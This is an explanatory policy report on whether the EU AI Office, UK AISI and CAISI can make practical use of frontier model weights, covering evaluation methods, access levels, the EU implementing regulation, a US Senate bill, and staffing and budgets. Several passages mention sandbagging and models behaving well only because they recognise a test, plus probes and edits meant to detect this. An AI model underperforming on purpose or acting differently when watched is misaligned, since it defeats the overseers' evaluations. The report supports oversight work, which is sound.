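# Whether government AI regulators can make practical use of frontier model weights

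## What model weights are and what a regulator could do with them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on those numbers. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights on machines they control and sell only the models' answers. Some governments can now demand access to the weights, or have proposed to. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explicitly lists weights among the things the European Commission may request. What a regulator would learn from them depends on what its staff can do with a very large file of numbers.

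### From a file of numbers to an answer

A RAND study on protecting model weights from theft (2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns from its training data. The researchers described them to SecurityWeek as "a very, very long series of numbers", often billions and sometimes trillions of them.

The weights produce an answer only when software runs them. The software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens for every three words), and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through the network layer by layer. The simplest kind of layer takes the incoming list x and computes f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of further learned numbers, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Without f, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The intermediate lists are called activations,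 and they change with every input, while the weights stay the same for every user. The last layer gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a page of output.

Whoever holds the file therefore needs other things to run the model, and RAND lists two. One is the architecture, the plan of the layers and their sizes, which an engineer might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power for inference, the running of a finished model. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. That figure probably makes the task look easier than a newcomer would find it, because it is the price on machines that someone has already bought and configured. A model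 with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes of memory before it processes any text. In practice, the holder also needs serving software that can spread a model of that size over many processors. The file also leaves out the instructions, filters and tools that a developer adds to the model in a deployed product.

### Why developers guard them

Weights are expensive to produce, though copying them costs little. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, so the figures are useful only as an indication of scale. The money pays for processor time, but the finished weights also reflect the training data and any techniques the developer discovered. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*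 that anyone who obtains the weights directly avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars of this work.

The other reason is control. When outsiders use a model through an API, an interface to the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it and cut off the customer. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot get the copy back. By RAND's count, a leading model had been stolen at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice.

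RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Giving a regulator a copy would add both another system to secure and more people with access. But RAND also observes that most uses of weights don't require reading the whole file, so they can go through an interface that resists copying. Much of the dispute is over whether this is true of a regulator's uses.

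### Four uses, from the easiest to the hardest

The simplest use of weights is to run the model. A public body can then test what the model can do without filters, for instance whether it gives real help with a cyberattack. It could do much of this testing through the developer's API, but its own copy gives it privacy, a version that does not change between tests, and as many attempts as its machines allow. Privacy may matter more to governments than to other testers. When the UK's science department, DSIT, set up its testing institute, it argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. Officials may not want to send questions based on that knowledge to a company's server.

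Seeing the model's token probabilities also reduces the sampling a tester needs to do. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only outputs must collect about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With token probabilities, the tester can run the model once over that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely it is. This gives the probability of only one exact wording, though, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

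Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The tester supplies examples, and the software measures how far the model's output is from them. For each weight, it then calculates which direction of change would reduce the error (the gradient) and moves the weight a small step that way. Fine-tuning can show a public body whether a model has an ability that it does not display in ordinary tests, and how easily its refusals can be removed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it among the methods that give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. Training every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, although some variants need less because they train only a small add-on. Fine-tuning also takes judgement, because a tester who trains the model on too many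 worked solutions may teach it the skill that the test was meant to detect.

Reading activations takes less computation, since the software only has to save numbers it would otherwise discard, but nobody knows in advance what those numbers mean. Interpretability research tries to find out, and one of its tools is the probe. A researcher records activations while the model processes statements known to be true and statements known to be false, trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, and then applies it to new cases. A regulator could use such tools to look for signs that a harmless-looking answer does not match what the model represents internally. For example, a model may represent internally that it is being tested, which is relevant to detecting sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. But a probe finds a correlation, and it may be detecting tone or topic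 rather than the property the researcher meant to measure.

Researchers have to edit a model's internals to show that an internal signal causes a behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. They change some activations during a run, or some of the weights, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. If a model stops behaving well once they suppress its internal signal for "this is a test", that is evidence that the good behaviour depended on the signal. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such edits uncovered dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. But a clumsy edit can damage the model in general, and a change in behaviour is then weak evidence of what the edited part does.

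The ranking is based on the expertise each use requires and, above all, on how hard its results are to interpret. A ranking by hardware cost would be different, because fine-tuning a frontier model can take far more machine time than recording its activations.

### How deep the access goes, and where the weights sit

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the weights and all the activations. The table follows the division proposed by Charnock and colleagues.

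| Use | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Outputs only | Token probabilities and raw scores as well | Everything the run computes |
| Fine-tuning | No | On the tester's own data | Also with a training objective of the tester's own design |
| Reading activations | No | Selected activations | All activations |
| Editing internals | No | Little or none | Yes |

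Black-box testers can still see much more than customers do. A developer may give them a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, or may switch off the filters around the model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This gives testers one less reason to fine-tune a model themselves, as long as they trust the developer to have disabled the safeguards well.

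The borders between the levels are a matter of convention. The table counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, although it changes the weights, because a tester can order it through an interface without seeing them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, instead separates reading a model's internals from writing to them, and counts both fine-tuning and edits to activations as writing. Its white-box level also includes training data and internal documentation. A law or contract that promises "white-box access" may therefore leave much to negotiate, and it may leave out time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate dimension of access.

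Arrangements differ in whose machines hold the weights. In one, the public body has custody, meaning it holds a copy on machines it owns or rents. It can then use the weights in all four ways, and the developer cannot watch what it does, but it has to supply the hardware, the engineers and the protection against theft.

In another arrangement, the body inspects the weights where the developer keeps them, either on site or through a special interface. Charnock and colleagues point out that even white-box work can be done without the weights leaving the developer's servers. The developer then does most of the engineering. Unless somebody checks, it also decides which version of the model the inspectors examine, and it may be able to see their queries. To address the last problem, the EU regulation allows the European Commission to require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access.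 The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download for free. A public body needs no legal power to study these models, and it doesn't have to keep the weights secret, because, as RAND notes, securing a particular copy has no value once a model is public. The body still needs computers and staff. Open-weight models are therefore a fairly clean test of its capacity, because a body that does little with weights it can download for free would be unlikely to do much more with weights it had to demand.

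### Testing institutes and regulators

Two of the public bodies with the most practice in examining frontier models have no power to regulate them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the British government. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 under voluntary agreements with developers, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the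 companies is legally required to heed its results. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* found that it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

The AI Office is the department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. Its first formal requests to developers, in late August, were for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office may evaluate a model itself if that information proves insufficient. In May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission was still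 relying on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it a model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had already tested directly.

So testers have most of the practical experience, while regulators have most of the legal power. The testers' experience is still relevant to regulators, because a regulator evaluating a model would use the same methods, hire from the same small pool of specialists and face the same engineering problems. Transformer adds that UK AISI's work already feeds into regulatory regimes in Britain. But testers work with developers who have agreed to help, and a regulator investigating a possible breach may find a developer's engineers much less forthcoming. On the other hand, a regulator might be able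 to compel more access than developers offer testers.

A regulator's findings also have to withstand a challenge from the provider. Before the European Commission can fine a provider, it must present its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, open its file to the provider's outside experts. A transcript of the model doing something prohibited would probably withstand that scrutiny, but a probe reading might not, even if it would persuade a research team.

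Whether weights are useful to a public body depends on which findings require them, and which of those findings it could produce with the staff and computers it has or could plausibly get. API access to a version of the model without refusals may be enough to show that the model can help with a cyberattack. Showing that a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested requires access to its internals, though perhaps on the developer's premises. The case for a public body holding its own copy of the weights is strongest when the developer must not see the test questions, or when the public body has reason to doubt that the model on the developer's servers is the one it asked for.

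## What laws and agreements let governments demand

Of the EU, the United States and Britain, only the EU has a law in force that lets officials demand a frontier model's weights. A Senate bill would create such a power in the US, but for now the American and British governments test models with the developers' consent. The exact wording of these texts determines whether officials can take custody of a copy of the weights or only work on the developer's copy.

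### The European power

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*, consolidated text of July 2026), the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information the Office has already gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate models the Act classes as posing systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

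That sentence does not mention weights, but the European Commission included them when it set out the details of the power in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Article 2 lists APIs, "internal access", source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. It also covers any access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

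The Commission can also set minimum requirements for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). These requirements can shorten testing. If a tester needs 30,000 answers and each takes ten seconds, the test would take three and a half days through an interface that handles one request at a time, but 50 minutes through one that handles a hundred at once. In effect, the Commission can use the provider's processors instead of its own, although the regulation contains no rule on who pays for them.

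Article 2 leaves open whether "access to model weights" includes taking a copy away. Much of the article makes sense only if the model stays where it is. If the Commission were running the model on its own machines, it would have little use for the provider's hosting infrastructure or for an order to switch off the provider's logs. But a decision requesting access must specify the technical means and conditions, and nothing in the article stops the Commission from specifying a transfer. The provider could then object that a transfer fails the regulation's test of being "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and it's hard to predict who would win.

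Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Help Net Security reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €1.2 billion for a provider with a turnover of €40 billion. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation lets officials seize the weights, so a developer more afraid of losing them than of the fine could still refuse. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to give access would probably not be enough by itself.

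The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work instead of its own staff. It can choose them through an open call, a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or funding with any provider, and contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The power to appoint them may be the most practical part of the regulation for an office with few specialists, although many people who know how to examine a frontier model have recently worked for a developer.

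### The dispute over the draft

The Commission's draft dates from March 2026, and industry objected in April. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted that the wording of Article 92 is deliberately open-ended, but argued that the draft went considerably further than the Act. It wanted the Commission to delete weights, source code and employee-level access from the list, and to replace "modify" with "inspect", arguing that Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, not intervene in it. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from an association of computer, communications and internet firms, made a similar argument about proportionality. It wanted API access to be the preferred method and any access to the model to be a last resort, since the Act limits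 the AI Office to data strictly necessary for its work.

BSA's main argument on weights was that the AI Office could do everything it needs through controlled API access with audit trails, joint testing protocols or secure environments that keep the weights in the developer's custody. But a secure environment on the developer's servers can allow full white-box work, so the argument is much stronger against handing over a copy of the weights than against giving access to them. BSA also gave fine-tuning as an example of a capability beyond what a regulator requires, although evaluators use it themselves.

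The security objections are harder to dismiss. Regulators expect developers to keep tight control over their weights, and BSA thought compelled access would contradict this and encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. CCIA Europe complained that the draft disregarded the Act's requirement that authorities protect the sensitive information they obtain. The final regulation explicitly extends that requirement to outside experts, but it sets no technical standard for storing a frontier model's weights. The lack of a standard is a serious gap if inspectors take a copy of the weights, but it matters little if they work on the developer's premises.

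BSA pointed out that developers often offer a model through several cloud companies at once, and may have no contractual right to let officials into those companies' data centres. With an open-weight model, thousands of strangers may be running copies that the developer doesn't control. BSA wanted the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and to deal with cloud companies separately. The final text includes neither change. The problem matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. But an investigator who needs to examine a closed model as a particular cloud company serves it could lose time establishing who has to provide access.

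On logging, both sides had a reasonable point. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Uuk (2026) supported the power to switch logs off, because a provider that can watch the Commission's tests can adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied in effect that providers of the riskiest models need logs to meet their legal duty to secure those models. One possible compromise would be for the provider to keep recording which accounts connect and how much data leaves its servers, but not the Commission's questions.

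Uuk also welcomed the explicit mention of weights, because it provides legal certainty and because some risks do not show up in tests through an API. His main example was a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", and Uuk concluded that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. This example is a good argument for deeper access than METR had, but it does not quite establish a need for weights, because a developer can supply a model's written reasoning through an interface. A regulator would need activations or weights only if it suspected that the written reasoning was misleading or incomplete.

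The consultation changed the procedure more than the scope.

| Point | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | On the list | On the list |
| Link between access and purpose | No necessity test, as BSA complained | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Commission may order the provider to "disable and remove" it | Commission may order the provider to disable it, to the extent necessary for integrity and confidentiality |
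| Outside experts | No declaration of interests; no formal way for providers to object | Declaration of interests; providers may submit reasoned observations; Commission may end an appointment |
| Sharing of real-time data | Commission defines the method | Commission defines the method, but may first invite proposals from the provider |
| Provider's reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

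CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to reply, and BSA for a compulsory dialogue before any request for access, but that dialogue remains optional under Article 92. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, had recommended an explicit right to versions of a model without its safeguards, evaluation periods that match the model's complexity, and published summaries of the findings. None of these is in the regulation, although the Commission could probably obtain a safeguard-free version if the provider's employees have one. He also noticed that the Act and the draft both mention periodic penalty payments, which would build up for as long as a provider refused, but give no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final text doesn't supply these either, which would matter in a dispute with a provider willing to pay a single fine.

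### What the Commission has requested so far

The AI Office began by requesting information. Mondaq describes one set of requests, from late August 2026, about how providers secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor them after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies, and that the requests did not imply that a violation had been found.

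No formal request for weights, or for any other access under Article 92, had become public by early December 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December), Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, still described the information requests as the Office's first formal step and added that the Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, so it could also have kept a request for access confidential. But starting with information requests fits the law, because the Office must find a provider's information insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance, and four months is not long for that.

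### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. The bill would apply to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a trillion weights, all active on every token, would exceed that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

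Developers of such systems would have to take part in a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to "provide to the Secretary" the materials the programme needs, which may include code, training data, weights and architecture details. This is closer to a right to a copy than the European wording, since a developer that only lets officials work on its own servers has arguably not provided the weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. At the minimum rate, that is $365 million a year, which is less than the EU's maximum for a very large company, but the bill sets no upper limit on the total.

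Under the bill, a developer that had joined the programme and handed over what the Secretary requested could release its system whatever the tests found. The programme's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's provisions on capacity are thin. The Secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme that offers classified testing, attacks models as skilfully as sophisticated adversaries would, and recommends ways to contain dangerous systems. The bill contains no budget, staffing level or special hiring powers. It mentions resources only for the later plan, in which the Secretary should suggest any additional funding that permanent oversight may need. It also sets no rules for how the department should protect weights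 once it has them. By contrast, a House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029 and have the centre evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for later regulation. It was written by a member of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The paper's main criticism was that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or using it internally. This is true of automatic disclosure, but the bill would also require anyone who produces or owns a covered system for use in commerce to provide materials on request, whether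 or not the system has been released. The Secretary could therefore arguably request the weights of a finished model that its developer was still using only in-house, provided the department knew the model existed.

The bill has not had a vote. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for one, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". The opposition it describes is to AI regulation in general, not to the clause on weights. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Meanwhile, other senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill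 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). At a hearing the next day, Hawley mostly argued for product liability for AI developers rather than for the bill, as *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported.

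S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The November elections probably improved the prospects for some kind of AI law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic senators in the next Congress, four short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. Even if a bill passes, Trump could veto it, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

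### Access by agreement

Without a statute, the American government relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that the three companies had agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. All five leading American developers were then taking part. The article describes early access to models and does not mention weights. An agreement could in principle provide as much access as a law could require, since a developer can consent to whatever it likes, but CAISI has no legal remedy if a developer withdraws or offers less than CAISI needs.

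In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that adds a second voluntary channel, mainly for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government develops classified tests to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that, by its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or preclearance.

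The order's access clause, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), covers "access to covered frontier models" under protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The quoted words do not mention weights. The detailed terms belong in a framework that the administration completed at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. The framework may therefore provide for some form of access to weights, but outsiders cannot check. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critical commentary, objected that the public would not learn which companies take part, what criteria the evaluators use or whether they are competent.

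Participation may be less voluntary than it looks. Mondaq's article suggests that developers who stay out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. This pressure might get officials access to a model quickly, but it gives them no defined right to any particular depth of access. The accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump in September does little to change this because, as AP reports, it focuses on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits.

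Britain has no statute that gives UK AISI a right to a model or its weights. UK AISI has still been able to test frontier models, as it did in its early tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but without a legal power, the developer decides how deeply it can examine a model and for how long. If a developer refused a request for weights, UK AISI could try to persuade it or go without.

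## Staff, budgets and computing power of the public bodies

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three public bodies, but the unit that would examine a model has only about 40 people. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. CAISI probably has the least money of the three, although the published figures cover different years and count different things.

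### UK AISI and CAISI

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's website listed funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that the institute had about 250 staff that August, about 90 of them technical. The number of technical staff has therefore grown slowly since then.

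HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October, but did not say over how many years. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same budget included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That unit might one day want access to weights too.

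Published comparisons of the British and American budgets disagree, mostly because of a loan. A November Associated Press article, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Transformer counted about $15 million for the year because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the rate used in October by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million. That is 5.9 times CAISI's funding with that year's share of the loan and 8.9 times without it.

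The second result is closer to one-ninth than one-eighth, so the November article may have used a different British figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that UK AISI would get £240 million of a £2 billion settlement for AI, and Highways Magazine reported that the settlement runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million, which is eight times CAISI's regular appropriation. Both ratios are defensible, and choosing between them depends mainly on whether a temporary loan counts as budget.

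Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the comparison used UK AISI's 2025 total of about 250, CAISI has at most about 80 people. It may well have fewer, because $15 million divided among 80 people is less than $190,000 each to cover salaries, computing and contractors. Transformer nevertheless described CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

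CAISI's leadership has been less stable. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned within months. The House draft that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI has not become law. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its budget to only $20 million, because a House rule stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. That $20 million would be less than a quarter of what UK AISI gets.

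### The AI Office's recruitment

The AI Office's total headcount is a poor guide to its ability to examine models, because the Office also promotes research and innovation and enforces other parts of the AI Act. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* in June 2026. She said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for testing whether a model can hack, or for inspecting the servers it runs on, but interpretability is a different specialism.

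Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that drew on Politico, gave 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would have roughly doubled the unit. Those 38 were probably the existing team, because the New York Times still counted only about 40 people there in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

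The Office's total staff has also grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By autumn 2025 it had just over 125 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. A Commission official put the total at about 145 in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. That is roughly the number the Commission had announced for the Office's opening two years earlier.

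Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who has led it since January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecommunications and technology policy but, according to tportal, no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May despite dozens of candidates. The Office has since filled it.

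Pay is part of the explanation. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and a few have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would pay for ten people at $1 million each, and one of the largest packages would exceed UK AISI's annual budget.

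But UK AISI cannot match those salaries either, yet it has recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It pays more than the normal civil service rate and advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and takes several months to fill each post, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The Office may lose as many specialists to these constraints as to its pay scale. It has attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

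The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). In September, eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, as AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported. The researcher Théophile Touzet suggested more than 150, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for 200 across the compliance and safety units. Most of these people were campaigning for stronger enforcement, and their similar figures may not be independent. Even so, 160 doesn't look excessive beside UK AISI, which had about 250 people in 2025 and has no law to enforce. Many of the 160 would presumably be lawyers and policy officials, so far fewer would be able to work with weights.

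The Office's budget is harder to compare. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, another think tank, but does not say what period this covers.

### Help from outside

Contractors can make up for some of the missing staff. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the AI Office issued a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance in six lots, an average of about €1.5 million each. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. Under the European Commission's tender notice, contractors would run workshops on how each kind of harm could come about, propose thresholds for concern, and build evaluation tools that only the Commission can see.

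FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium for the weapons lot. It has promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, had already won a contract from CAISI for similar evaluations (SecureBio 2026). The overlap may spare the two governments some duplicated work, but it also suggests that few organisations can do these evaluations.

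By contracting out work, the Office avoids its salary scales and probably its citizenship rule for staff. However, FAR.AI could use an API to do most of what it has promised. An interpretability study would need different specialists, whom the Commission could appoint as independent experts. Christoph warns that the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the Office's own staff.

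### Computing power

UK AISI has a large advantage in computing power. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through Britain's AI Research Resource and the national programme for larger supercomputers. That sum is the value of shared national machines, so UK AISI cannot spend it on other things. The best-documented machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,444 H100 GPUs (processors widely used for AI), according to a government call for research proposals, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge are together a £300 million investment, more than four times UK AISI's annual budget.

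UK AISI doesn't say how many GPU hours it gets, but the terms for other users give some idea of what a large project might receive. Under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, researchers can apply for up to 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months. Over a year, that amounts to 160 GPUs running day and night, or about 3% of the machine's capacity. That should be ample for running a very large model, and UK AISI's priority may entitle it to more.

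But Isambard-AI is shared with universities and companies, so it suits open-weight models much better than a copy of a closed model's weights. UK AISI would probably need separate machines, or at least a strictly isolated part of Isambard-AI, before a developer would willingly hand over such a copy.

Limited computing power also constrains ordinary testing. In July, UK AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's ability to hack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A body with a small computing budget may therefore miss dangerous abilities even when it needs only the model's answers.

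There seem to be no comparable public figures for CAISI or the AI Office. CAISI has sought a contractor to host models for it, which suggests it lacks enough suitable machines of its own. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, possibly the Department of Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might also get computing power from that department. The AI Office needs fewer machines as long as it works on the provider's hardware.

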